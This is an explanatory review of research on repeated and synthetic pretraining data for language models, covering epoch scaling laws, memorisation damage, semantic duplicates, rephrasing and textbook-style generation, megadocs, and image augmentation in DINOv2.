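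They found that the extra loss, compared with fresh text at equal compute, depends mainly on one quantity:

z = (k − 1) × N / U

extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte

N is the number of parameters. For a model with 300 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens in total, four epochs of 1.5 billion tokens give a z of 0.6 and an extra loss of about 0.01 bits per byte. Twelve epochs of 0.5 billion tokens give a z of 6.6 and an extra loss of about 0.15 bits per byte.

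The formula helps reconcile studies that disagree on whether larger models tolerate less repetition. If the unique text stays fixed while the model grows, z grows too. In runs on one billion unique tokens, loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. If the unique text grows in proportion to the model, z hardly changes. In runs on web text that scaled this way, the best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models of 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

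These results also show a weakness in the effective-data formula. It treats each repeat as either helpful or useless, never harmful, so it can't predict a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text would give. Yet about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with such an epoch ended with a higher loss. The earlier researchers knew that loss can rise but left such runs out of their fit, reasoning that a developer can stop training sooner.

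The order of the repeats also affects loss. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Repetition also starts to raise loss sooner when the text is more predictable. Small models trained for 16 epochs on code ended 0.16 bits per byte above their lowest loss, while those trained on books were still at their lowest loss.

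One remedy for heavy repetition is to split words into different tokens each time a text is repeated. This lowered loss by 0.154 bits per byte at 16 epochs but raised it slightly at four or fewer. None of these runs used weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small and reduces the harm from repetition, so the best epoch counts may be higher in ordinary training.

### Repeating a small part many times

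Spreading repeats evenly over a dataset does less harm than concentrating them in a small part of it. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In a typical run, 90 percent of the tokens came from text used only once, and 10 percent came from a much smaller set repeated many times.

Repeating a large set of data a few times did little damage, as did repeating a tiny set very many times. The damage was surprisingly large between these extremes. When a model with 800 million parameters saw 0.1 percent of the data 100 times, its test loss rose nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model.

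Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorising the repeated text uses up part of the model's capacity, and they give a rough calculation to show why training would favour this. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token and one half its size about 2.2, while perfectly memorised text has a loss of 0. If memorising the repeated tenth makes the model as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is

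0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorisation even though the model gets worse at new text. The model cannot memorise the repeated set if it is large and each document appears only a few times, while memorising a tiny set takes little capacity.

Repeated data harmed copying more than general performance in some models. To test copying, the researchers measured loss on a paragraph from *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times in the prompt. When repeats made up 3 percent of training tokens, at the most harmful repeat count, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size, although their general test loss matched that of models at most 15 percent smaller. The researchers also found damage to induction heads, which are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In a very small model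 trained with repeats, the probability of completing "Pot" as "Potters" was below 4 percent at the name's last three appearances in the paragraph, compared with above 97 percent in one trained without repeats.

Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, although the Chinchilla rule recommends training larger models on more tokens. A model with 10 million parameters therefore saw 10,000 tokens per parameter, while one with 800 million saw 125. As a result, the effect of model size is mixed with the effect of training length relative to size.

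### Measuring the damage in compute

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* repeats the experiment with training lengths that grow with model size. The researchers trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. They used 5 to 80 training tokens per parameter, but trained the largest model only at 20. Repeats always made up 10 percent of the training tokens, so a higher repeat count meant a smaller repeated set. For the largest model, trained on 6.9 billion tokens, the 10 percent could be 69 million tokens seen 10 times or 69,000 tokens seen 10,000 times.

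Loss again peaked at an intermediate repeat count, at 1.0 to 4.2 percent above the loss without repeats. To express this in compute, the researchers fitted a scaling law to six runs without repeats:

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

They then solved it for C, which gives the compute C* that a run without repeats would need to reach a given loss. The compute-equivalent loss is the share of the compute that repetition in effect wastes:

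compute-equivalent loss = 1 − C*/C

The 344-million-parameter model used about 1.42 × 10^19 FLOPs, for which the law predicts a loss of 2.93. A loss of 3.005 is 2.6 percent higher, and the law predicts it for 0.95 × 10^19 FLOPs, or 67 percent of the compute. This corresponds to the worst case that the researchers measured for this model, a compute-equivalent loss of 0.33. The curve is so flat at this point that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

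The worst case changes with model size:

| Parameters | Most harmful repeat count | Size of the repeated set | Compute-equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | about 1,400 | 50,000 tokens | 0.19 |
| 344 million | about 155 | 4.5 million tokens | 0.33 |

The most harmful repeat count falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of parameters (as N^−0.96), and training length has little effect on it. Extrapolated to 7 billion parameters, the trend would put this count at about eight, close to the seven repeats that the developers of Olmo 3 allow for their best web pages. But a model of that size is twenty times larger than any in the study, and for still larger models the trend gives fewer than one repeat, which is meaningless.

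Although the compute-equivalent loss grows with model size, repetition raises the loss itself by less in larger models. By the fitted law, the increase in the worst case is about 0.17 for the smallest model and 0.08 for the largest. Chai and Xiong saw a similar decline when they trained on 20 tokens per parameter and filled half of the budget with text seen eight times. On web text, this raised loss by 0.032 bits per byte in a model with 45 million parameters and by 0.022 in one with 1.2 billion. The compute-equivalent loss still grows because larger models sit on a flatter part of the loss curve, where closing even a small gap takes a lot of compute.

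The peak is well supported, since it appears across model sizes and training lengths. The figure of 67 percent is less certain because it comes from one training run per setting and a three-parameter curve fitted to six points. The study also tested only one share of repeated tokens and only exact copies of whole documents.

### Why the damage peaks in the middle

The same pattern appears in linear regression, which has no attention heads or layers. In the version that *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* analyses, the correct answer depends on many features of an example, but the model receives only some of them. The hidden features act like random noise. This noise mostly averages out over many different examples, but copies of one example all have the same hidden features, so their noise adds up and the model fits it as if it were a real relationship.

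The simplest case has one visible feature, always equal to +1 or −1. Suppose the learner sees n examples once and d examples r times each. Its expected test error is then the error due to the hidden features, multiplied by

1 + (n + r²d) / (n + rd)²

An example repeated r times adds r to the amount of data but r² to the noise. The noise divided by the square of the amount of data is 0.0010 for 1,000 different examples, 0.0019 for 900 single examples plus 10 seen 10 times each, and 0.0109 for 900 single examples plus one seen 100 times.

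With one visible feature, concentrating the repeats on fewer examples always increases the error. A learner with many visible features has many weights to fit, and a single example can distort them in only one direction, however often it is repeated. Repetition therefore does the most damage when the repeated set is large enough to distort the weights in many directions and each example recurs often enough to outweigh the rest of the data. In the researchers' simulations, the most damaging repeated set was larger for learners with more visible features, as it was for larger language models.

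The result shows that a peak can arise without anything specific to language models. It does not rule out the memory-capacity explanation, and the researchers call their regression an explanatory toy model.

### Copies in different words

In all of these experiments, a repeat is an exact copy. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a text that has the same meaning but a different form can also act as a copy.

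The researchers compared gradients, the lists of small parameter changes that training on a document would cause. If two documents have similar gradients, the model learns much the same thing from both. They altered each of 1,000 documents in several ways, including translating it into Chinese, French and German, dropping 5 percent of the words, and capitalising every other letter. They then used many models to measure the cosine similarity between the gradients of the original and altered versions.

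In weaker models, the gradients of an English text and its translation were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English texts. In stronger models, they were consistently more similar. The similarity also increased during training, and did so sooner in larger models. Training on both a post about pruning apple trees and its German translation may thus be close to repeating the post for a large model, but not for a small one.

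Large collections also contain more such pairs than small samples suggest. The researchers computed embeddings for about 190 million documents from the deduplicated FineWeb-Edu, drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million, and measured the average similarity between each document and its nearest neighbour in the sample. Similarity rose along a predictable curve up to about a million documents, and much faster beyond 10 million. This is plausible because a larger sample is more likely to contain both members of a matching pair. In a collection of 44 million synthetic documents, similarity departed from the curve at a sample size about a tenth as large, which suggests that the synthetic text was less varied.

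To estimate what this does to learning, Kazdan and colleagues derived an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1) / K)

Here n is the number of documents the model trains on, and K is the number of distinct meanings among them, all equally common. The similarity ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how alike the gradients of two documents with the same meaning are. For example, if a model trains on 100 million documents with 50 million distinct meanings and ρ is 0.1, as it might be for a weak model, the documents are equivalent to 100 million / (1 + 0.1 × 2) ≈ 83 million independent ones. If ρ is 0.8, as it might be for a strong model, they are equivalent to 100 million / (1 + 0.8 × 2) ≈ 38 million. As n grows and K stays fixed, n_eff approaches K/ρ, which is 500 million for the weak model and 62.5 million for the strong one.

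The researchers then trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text drawn at random, with repeats, from sets of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Small models did about as well with a small set as with practically unlimited text. For larger models, the loss penalty grew quickly. A developer who tests a dataset only on small models could therefore miss this penalty.

Part of this difference arises because the larger models repeated the data more often. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw ten times as many tokens as the smallest and went through the same small set ten times as often. The experiment shows that a limited supply of text does more harm as models and training runs grow together, but it does not separate the effect of model size from that of training length.

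It also used exact repeats in place of translations and other semantic duplicates, because models small enough for the researchers to train don't recognise semantic duplicates well. Kazdan and colleagues call this a pessimistic stand-in, since even a strong model can learn something from a second wording. Neither their training runs nor those in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* used models larger than 344 million parameters. The gradient measurements suggest that semantic duplicates would hurt large models more, but the size of that harm has not been measured.

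## Controlled experiments on synthetic text

A developer who runs out of good web text can repeat it, but each repeat helps less than the one before. The developer can also add synthetic text, either written in textbook style or rephrased from web pages. Most experimental results favour mixing rephrased text with ordinary web text, but the results differ on the size of the gain, which pages are worth rewriting and how capable the generator has to be.

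### From one post to two kinds of synthetic text

Suppose the hobbyist's post about apple trees contains this invented paragraph:

> Finally got round to the old Bramley last weekend!! Late winter is best btw, before the buds open, when you can actually see the branches. Took out everything dead or crossing. Don't get greedy tho. More than a quarter of the wood in one year and it throws up loads of water shoots, ask me how I know lol. Pics below, don't forget to subscribe!

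A generator with instructions to turn the page into questions and answers might produce this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When is the best time to prune an old apple tree? | Late winter, before the buds open, when the branches are easy to see. |
| Which branches should come out? | Dead branches and branches that cross each other. |
| How much wood is it safe to remove in one year? | No more than a quarter. Heavier pruning makes the tree grow many water shoots. |

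All the facts come from the post, so the generator has to understand the text but needs no knowledge of apple trees. For textbook-style data, it would receive only a topic such as "pruning fruit trees", and everything in the chapter, including any mistakes, would come from its training.

WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training, 2024) popularised rephrasing. It used a generator to rewrite web pages in a few fixed styles, such as a Wikipedia article or a set of questions and answers. Nemotron-CC, from Nvidia, varied the generator's instructions according to the quality of the page. It paraphrased poorer pages in the style of Wikipedia, and turned better ones into varied questions, condensed versions, lists of facts and textbook-like passages.

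*Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave the generator more freedom. Its method, REWIRE, treats a web page as a rough draft. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model identifies the page's purpose, plans a better version and writes it. In one example, the model turned a page of meaningless sentences scattered around the search phrase "insert excel into onenote" into an orderly guide with three ways to do this. None of the three was on the original page, so REWIRE falls somewhere between rephrasing and textbook-style writing.

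### The phi models and Cosmopedia

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) drew attention to textbook-style data with phi-1, a Microsoft model for writing Python code. The model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on only 7 billion tokens. Most of these came from existing code that a classifier had picked for its educational value, and about 1 billion came from textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5.

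Phi-1 solved 50.6 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, at the first attempt. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a paper on code models, lists 29.3 percent for a model with 16.1 billion parameters and 577 billion training tokens, and 35.9 percent for one with 540 billion parameters. Current models score much higher, but in 2023 these results suggested that a small amount of well-chosen text could replace a much larger amount of ordinary text.

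Much of phi-1's gain on HumanEval came from training on synthetic exercises, which raised the concern that some were close copies of the test problems. "Textbooks Are All You Need" reports that a standard search for overlapping text found no contamination. The researchers then removed every exercise that even vaguely resembled a HumanEval problem, more than 40 percent of the set, and retrained the model. It still outperformed StarCoder, a much larger open code model. This check is stronger than most developers run, and it makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation for the gain. However, the remaining exercises were still short programming tasks, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of programming.

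The follow-up, phi-1.5, extended the approach to common-sense reasoning. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) compares three versions of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, one trained on filtered web data, one on synthetic text without web data, and one on both. On five reasoning tests, the first averaged 53 percent and the other two each averaged 64 percent. On HumanEval, the three scored 17.2, 34.1 and 41.4 percent respectively, so adding web data to the synthetic text helped with code.

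Cosmopedia (2024) is an open dataset of the same type. It contains over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, on topics drawn partly from web pages. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, found that summarizing web text, a much simpler method, can work nearly as well. The company trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half of them good web text. The average score on 14 benchmarks was 45.5 when the other half repeated the same web text, 47.1 when it was Cosmopedia, and 46.7 when it was plain summaries of the web text by an 8-billion-parameter model. Much of Cosmopedia's benefit may therefore come from packing more information into each token.

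### Synthetic text alone and in mixtures

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison of the two kinds of synthetic text in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, which took over 100,000 GPU-hours. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rephrased web pages in clear, Wikipedia-like English, turned web pages into questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. They trained models on each of these three types alone and on mixtures with 33 or 67 percent synthetic text, and measured loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of English text.

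| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No significant gain |
| 33 or 67 percent rephrased text | Substantially lower loss |
| Textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| 67 percent textbooks | Higher loss |
| 33 percent textbooks | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

With larger training sets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. A modest difference in loss can produce such a large speedup because the data term of the scaling law, B/D^β, shrinks slowly as the number of tokens D grows. For example, if β is 0.3 and the term is 0.20, ten times as many tokens would halve it to 0.10. A mixture that lowers the loss by 0.10 therefore counts as ten times faster, and one that lowers it by 0.08 counts as about five times faster.

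The speed-up also excludes the compute used to generate the synthetic text. A 7-billion-parameter generator needs roughly 14 billion operations for each token it reads or writes, while training a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 6 billion per token. If each rewrite is as long as its source and a third of the training text is synthetic, the total is about 15 billion operations per training token instead of 6 billion. This reduces a five- to tenfold speed-up to a two- to fourfold one. Generation takes up a smaller share of the total compute when developers use the same text to train many models or much larger ones.

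The comparison was also with unfiltered Common Crawl text. Rephrasing removes some of the same junk as a filter, so part of the gain might have been available from filtering alone. Nguyen and colleagues used a stronger baseline, the top 10 percent of pages by the score of DCLM's quality classifier. They limited the pool so that training on these pages alone took four epochs. Then they added an equal amount of rewritten text and kept the total number of training tokens the same. This table shows scores on the 22-task index from DataComp-LM:

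| Model size | Filtered web text | Filtered and rewritten text | Filtered web text from a pool twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28.9 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| 3 billion | 36.2 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 7 billion | 42.0 | 44.5 | 42.5 |

Adding the rewrites helped at least as much as doubling the supply of web text, and it raised the largest model's MMLU score from 32.6 to 44.7 percent. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.3 points when 40 percent of its training text was rewritten but only 0.2 when half was. The two smaller models scored 27.0 and 31.7 when trained on rewritten text alone, lower than when trained on filtered web text alone.

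One study, *RePro* (2025), found, however, that the best output of a small model trained specifically to rephrase web pages beat the best web text even without mixing. Combining the two still gave the highest scores.

The studies also differ on whether synthetic text helps larger models more or less. From runs with 50 billion tokens each, Kang and colleagues predict that its advantage shrinks as models grow, and that large models trained only on rephrased text would do worse than those trained on web text. Nguyen and colleagues measured gains that grew with model size. They increased the training budget with model size and web text was scarce, whereas Kang and colleagues held the budget fixed and did not run out of web text. Rephrased text presumably helps more when the alternative is training on the same web text for a fourth time.

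### Which instructions work best

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares a dozen instructions for rewriting the same FineWeb pages, all rated 4 or 5 for educational value. For each instruction, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model rewrote about 10.5 billion tokens. The researchers then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

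| Instruction to the generator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Write a mathematical word problem with a worked solution | 15.31 |
| Write a table and a question about it | 14.83 |
| Write varied questions and answers (Nemotron-CC) | 14.58 |
| Write a list of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Write a step-by-step tutorial | 14.30 |
| *DCLM, with no synthetic text* | *13.77* |
| Continue the text (BeyondWeb) | 13.73 |
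| Plan and write an improved version (REWIRE) | 13.72 |
| Condense the text (Nemotron-CC) | 13.17 |
| Paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia (Nemotron-CC) | 13.14 |
| List the key information (Nemotron-CC) | 13.11 |
| Summarise (BeyondWeb) | 13.01 |
| *The original FineWeb pages, with no synthetic text* | *11.82* |
| Extract the knowledge (Nemotron-CC) | 11.81 |

Only five rewriting instructions outperform DCLM, the strongest web dataset in the comparison. All five impose a new structure on the page, while plain paraphrases and summaries do not outperform DCLM. DCLM consists of different pages from those being rewritten, so it is a demanding standard for judging a rewrite. All the rewrites except the last improved on their source pages.

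Part of the advantage may come from practice with the format of the tests. Tables, the second-best format, raised the score on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, by 18.72 points when a different generator wrote them. That gain alone adds about 1.6 points to the average over 12 benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday description, the score fell from 9.25 with DCLM to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that looks more like the benchmarks.

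Original web text made up for some of these weaknesses. Without it, the average fell from 14.30 to 12.32 for tutorials and from 14.83 to 13.74 for tables, but only from 15.31 to 15.20 for mathematical problems.

The best share of synthetic text in this study was between 60 and 80 percent. Kang and colleagues, who tested ten shares, put it at about 30 percent for Wikipedia-like rewrites. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50 percent in small runs towards 30 percent in larger ones, and for textbooks it was often below 5 percent in small runs. None of the ten shares lay between 20 and 50 percent, so the 30 percent figure is approximate. The studies probably disagree because one measured loss on ordinary prose and the other used benchmarks full of questions, and a model does better on text that resembles its training data.

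DatologyAI tested a similar explanation, that rephrasing helps by bringing the style of training text closer to the way people use models. It estimated that less than 2.7 percent of web text is conversational. Raising the share of natural conversations, such as forum questions and interview transcripts, from 3.67 to 50 percent improved the score from 43.2 to 44.1. Good rephrasing improved the score far more, so conversational style accounts for only a small part of the gain.

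The company's own method uses a mixture of formats and styles. It trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens, of which 60 percent came from RedPajama, a web collection with little filtering, and 40 percent from one of four synthetic datasets:

| Source of the synthetic text | Average of 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (RedPajama only) | 56.6 |
| WRAP, question-and-answer style | 58.4 |
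| Cosmopedia | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-CC, synthetic text from its best pages | 61.1 |
| BeyondWeb | 63.7 |

The model trained on BeyondWeb matched the final score of the model trained on RedPajama after 23.2 billion tokens, 7.7 times sooner. This comparison is again between synthetic text and largely unfiltered pages. The WRAP version rephrased RedPajama, while BeyondWeb rephrased DatologyAI's own selection from DCLM, so some of BeyondWeb's lead over WRAP may come from better source pages. The report concludes that good synthetic data takes "rigorous science and practical expertise", and DatologyAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells such expertise.

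### How capable the generator has to be

Nguyen and colleagues argue for a large generator because REWIRE draws on the model's own knowledge and reasoning, but they did not try a smaller one. The large generator used a lot of compute, about 88,000 GPU-hours for every 100 billion tokens.

Three other studies compared generators of different sizes, and each found that beyond some size, a larger generator helped little. In DatologyAI's test, text from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters led to scores of 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2, compared with 45.5 without synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model consistently better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one. Text from a 70-billion-parameter version was no better than the 8-billion-parameter model's for questions and answers, and worse for Wikipedia-like rewrites.

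Niklaus and colleagues varied both the generator and the model trained on its output, using the instruction to write mathematical problems:

| Model trained on the text | 270M generator | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
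| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

Every model did clearly worse with the smallest generator, and none gained consistently from generators larger than 1 billion parameters. The two largest models scored highest with the 12-billion-parameter generator, by 0.43 and 0.21 points, but scores varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points between random seeds, so these leads may be noise.

Accounting for task difficulty reduces the conflict with REWIRE. With REWIRE's instruction, which requires planning before writing, a 4-billion-parameter generator did better than a 1-billion-parameter one (14.58 against 13.72). This comparison also used good pages. A generator needs more knowledge to replace a page of nonsense with correct instructions than to turn a clear page into a table. No study has run the full REWIRE method, with its poor pages and strict selection of outputs, across a range of generator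 sizes, so the case for a 70-billion-parameter generator remains untested.

A generator's skill at rewriting matters more than its general ability. Among four generators of 7 to 14 billion parameters in DatologyAI's test, the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training data. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose training had included rewriting tasks. Averaged over the four new formats (problems, tables, frequently asked questions and tutorials), its text led to a score of 16.55, compared with 14.49 for text from Qwen 3, a model of the same size.

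Qwen 3 followed the instructions more faithfully than SmolLM2. In a sample of 1,000 mathematical problems, all of Qwen 3's outputs had a separate problem and solution, while only 68 percent of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. But in a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen 3 outputs opened with the same word. The researchers call this template collapse and suggest that the repetitive form leaves less to learn. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways.

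Uniform text is also harder to select from. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, assembled groups of 5,120 rephrased documents that had nearly equal average scores when documents were scored individually. They measured each group's value by training a model with and without it, and the values differed widely. A 400-million-parameter model trained further on groups chosen by this measure improved by 16.9 percent on tasks requiring free-form answers, compared with 6.3 percent for groups chosen by individual scores. The two methods did about equally well on multiple-choice tests. Measuring whole groups takes many training runs, so the experiment mainly shows how much a document-by-document filter can miss.

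Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 and the four new formats to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens. Generating it took about 14,700 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 352,000 for REWIRE's 400 billion tokens. The models trained on FinePhrase's tables mixed with good web text reached an average score of 17.18.

### Rewriting good pages and poor pages

REWIRE is meant to make use of pages that a filter would discard. About 82 percent of the rewritten documents in its final mixture came from pages outside the top 10 percent, and a page's quality score barely predicted the score of its rewrite (the rank correlation was 0.18, where 1 means identical rankings).

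Experiments in Portuguese suggest the opposite. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026), in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, took two 10-billion-token sets from a Portuguese web collection, one rated high and one rated low for educational or scientific content. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite each set in four styles. They then continued training Llama 2 7B, a mostly English model, either on a set and its rewrites or on the same originals repeated about four times.

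After 30 billion tokens, rewriting raised the average score on 44 Portuguese tasks by 3.4 points for the good pages and 0.5 points for the poor ones. When each run is judged by its best score instead, the gain for good pages is 2.5 points. A 1.1-billion-parameter model showed no clear pattern, and its best score was the same with the original poor pages as with the rewritten good ones. Each result comes from a single run.

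The rewritten sets also contained up to four times as many distinct tokens as the repeated sets, so variety may explain part of the gain. But variety increased for both good and poor pages, so it cannot easily explain why rewriting helped one kind much more than the other. Rewriting good pages lowered the general knowledge score from 48.2 to 44.8, perhaps because the generator distorted some facts.

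One difference in design probably explains much of the conflict. Almeida and colleagues mixed rewritten poor pages with the same poor originals, while Nguyen and colleagues mixed them with good ones. Niklaus and colleagues tried both arrangements, using the instruction to write a tutorial:

| Original web text in the mixture | No rewrites | Rewrites of good pages | Rewrites of poor pages |
|---|---|---|---|
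| Good pages | 11.82 | 14.30 | 12.99 |
| Poor pages | 8.83 | 13.61 | 9.63 |

Mixing rewrites with originals from the same pages raised the score by 2.5 points for good pages and 0.8 for poor ones, much as in Portuguese. A mixture of half rewritten poor pages and half good originals still scored 1.2 points higher than good originals alone. DatologyAI, which included good web text in every mixture, found the same order, with scores of 49.2 for rewrites of good pages, 48.6 for rewrites of ordinary pages and 45.6 for the ordinary pages themselves.

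Selection after rewriting also matters. Nguyen and colleagues kept only the top 10 percent of rewrites by classifier score, which would remove most rewrites that failed to improve a bad page. Almeida and colleagues describe no such step. Their generator was also a tenth the size of REWIRE's and had instructions to preserve the content, so it could do little for a page with almost no content.

The quality of the original pages also matters. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, rephrased German pages rated 1.5 to 2 out of 5, just below their cut-off of 2. In training runs of 20 billion tokens, a 2.7-billion-parameter model did as well when trained only on these rewrites as on pages that had passed the filter. The poor Portuguese pages had ratings as low as 0.5. Clearer wording improves a muddled page that contains useful facts, but a faithful rewrite of a page of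 adverts still contains little useful information.

When good pages are limited, these results favour rewriting them first and keeping the originals in the mixture. A developer can then rewrite poorer pages to add more text, provided they check the rewrites and still have good web text to mix with them.

### Joining rewrites into megadocs

A generator can rewrite the same page many times, but training usually scatters the versions among unrelated documents. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested whether it helps to keep them together. They call the resulting long documents megadocs and build them in two ways:

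- Stitching places all the rewrites of a page one after another and puts the original at the end.
- Stretching cuts the original into equal pieces and inserts a passage of reasoning at each cut, in which the generator explains how the text so far leads to what follows.

In the apple-tree example, stitching would put several retellings of the pruning advice before the hobbyist's post. Stretching would keep the post in order but might follow the advice to prune in late winter with an explanation of why bare branches make the work easier.

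The researchers had 200 million tokens of web text from 164,000 pages and trained 300-million-parameter models. They assumed text was scarce and compute unlimited, so for each method they tuned the number of epochs, the share of synthetic text and the weight decay until the loss stopped improving. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated up to 32 versions or passages per page.

Loss on held-out web text was 3.55 without synthetic data. With 32 separate rewrites of each page it fell to 3.41, although the rewrites were in the style of Wikipedia and the test text was not. To put such gains in terms of data, the researchers used a scaling law to estimate how much real text a model without synthetic data would need for the same loss. Data efficiency is that amount divided by the 200 million tokens they had:

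| Method, with 32 generations per page | Data efficiency | Equivalent amount of real text | Gain on three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewrites | 1.48 | 296 million tokens | 5% |
| Stitched megadocs | 1.64 | 328 million tokens | 6% |
| Stretched megadocs | 1.80 | 360 million tokens | 9% |

The benefit of separate rewrites had almost levelled off at 32 per page, but the advantage of megadocs over them was still growing. Megadocs lowered loss by 0.02 more than separate rewrites with 4 generations, and by 0.07 more with 32. They improved predictions of long scientific papers most, but also helped with documents of under 600 tokens.

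Much of the growing advantage comes from longer training. Models trained on megadocs could go through the real text up to 32 times before they began to overfit, compared with 16 times for separate rewrites, and could take about five times as many training steps. When every method used the settings that suited separate rewrites, megadocs kept a lead, but it no longer grew. In stitched megadocs, putting the original last worked slightly better than putting it first, possibly because reconstructing a detailed page from looser retellings is a harder and more useful task than the reverse.

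Structure across documents may help textbook-style data as well. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports that organising synthetic textbooks as whole books improves them for midtraining.

The generator in the megadoc experiment had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may be knowledge passed from a strong model to a weak one. Kim and colleagues reply that a model five times larger gained more from the same synthetic text, whereas one might expect it to gain less if the text merely made up for the smaller model's lack of knowledge. But the larger model was still much smaller than the generator. A decisive test would use a generator trained only on the text that the developer has, but the researchers could not afford to train one large enough to follow instructions.

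## Experiments on augmentation and on generated images and captions

Augmentation also produces new training examples from old ones, but without a generative model. A program makes small changes to each example while loading it, which takes almost no extra computation. Researchers have relied on this for years to train vision models. They have needed it less for language models, because most of those are trained on each text only a few times.

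### Altered copies of images

The most common operation is the random crop, which cuts out part of an image and usually resizes it. Colour augmentations shift the brightness and hue, turn the image grey or invert its bright pixels. Mixup blends two labelled images and their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70 percent apple tree and 30 percent garden shed gets a label split 70 to 30. This form of mixup needs labels, so it does not suit models that learn from images alone.

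Augmentation can help in two ways. If a model has to produce the same embedding for a photo and its grey copy, it learns to ignore colour; this is called invariance. Altered copies also enlarge the dataset, which makes it harder to memorise. Invariance hurts performance when the ignored feature matters, as colour does for telling ripe apples from unripe ones.

DINOv2, the image model from Meta, uses augmentation in this training loop:

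1. Cut two large and eight small crops from each image, and change the colours of each crop independently.
2. Compute embeddings of the large crops with a teacher network and of all ten crops with a student network.
3. Adjust the student so that its output for one crop moves closer to the teacher's output for another.
4. Update the teacher, which is a moving average of past versions of the student.

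The student also has to predict the teacher's features for patches hidden from it.

Older methods of this kind seemed to depend on colour changes. Two of them, SimCLR and BYOL, lost 27.6 and 13.1 points of ImageNet accuracy when they trained on resized crops alone. Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, tested whether this still holds for DINOv2 with more data. These are their results for a large model trained for 500 epochs on 142 million images:

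| Augmentation | ImageNet (percent) | Species recognition (percent) | Labelling every pixel (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with different colour changes for each crop | 84.4 | 73.6 | 45.6 |
| All, with the same colour changes for every crop of an image | 84.0 | 73.6 | 44.8 |
| Resized crops only | 83.5 | 71.1 | 44.4 |
| Crops without random resizing | 83.4 | 71.4 | 43.5 |

The version with shared colour changes separates the two roles. All crops of an image have the same tint, so matching them does not teach the model to ignore colour, but the model still trains on many differently coloured pictures. Sharing the changes lowered the ImageNet score by 1.3 points when the model was trained on ImageNet itself, which has about a million images, but by only 0.4 points when it was trained on 142 million. On the small set, removing the colour changes lowered the score much more than sharing them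 did. Most of the benefit of the colour changes therefore came from the additional pictures, which a developer with enough real images can do without.

Two other results fit this explanation. Without colour changes, longer training on the million images made the model worse, as overfitting would, but longer training on the larger sets improved it. The gap between full augmentation and crops alone grew with model size, from 0.6 points for the smallest models to 1.5 for the largest.

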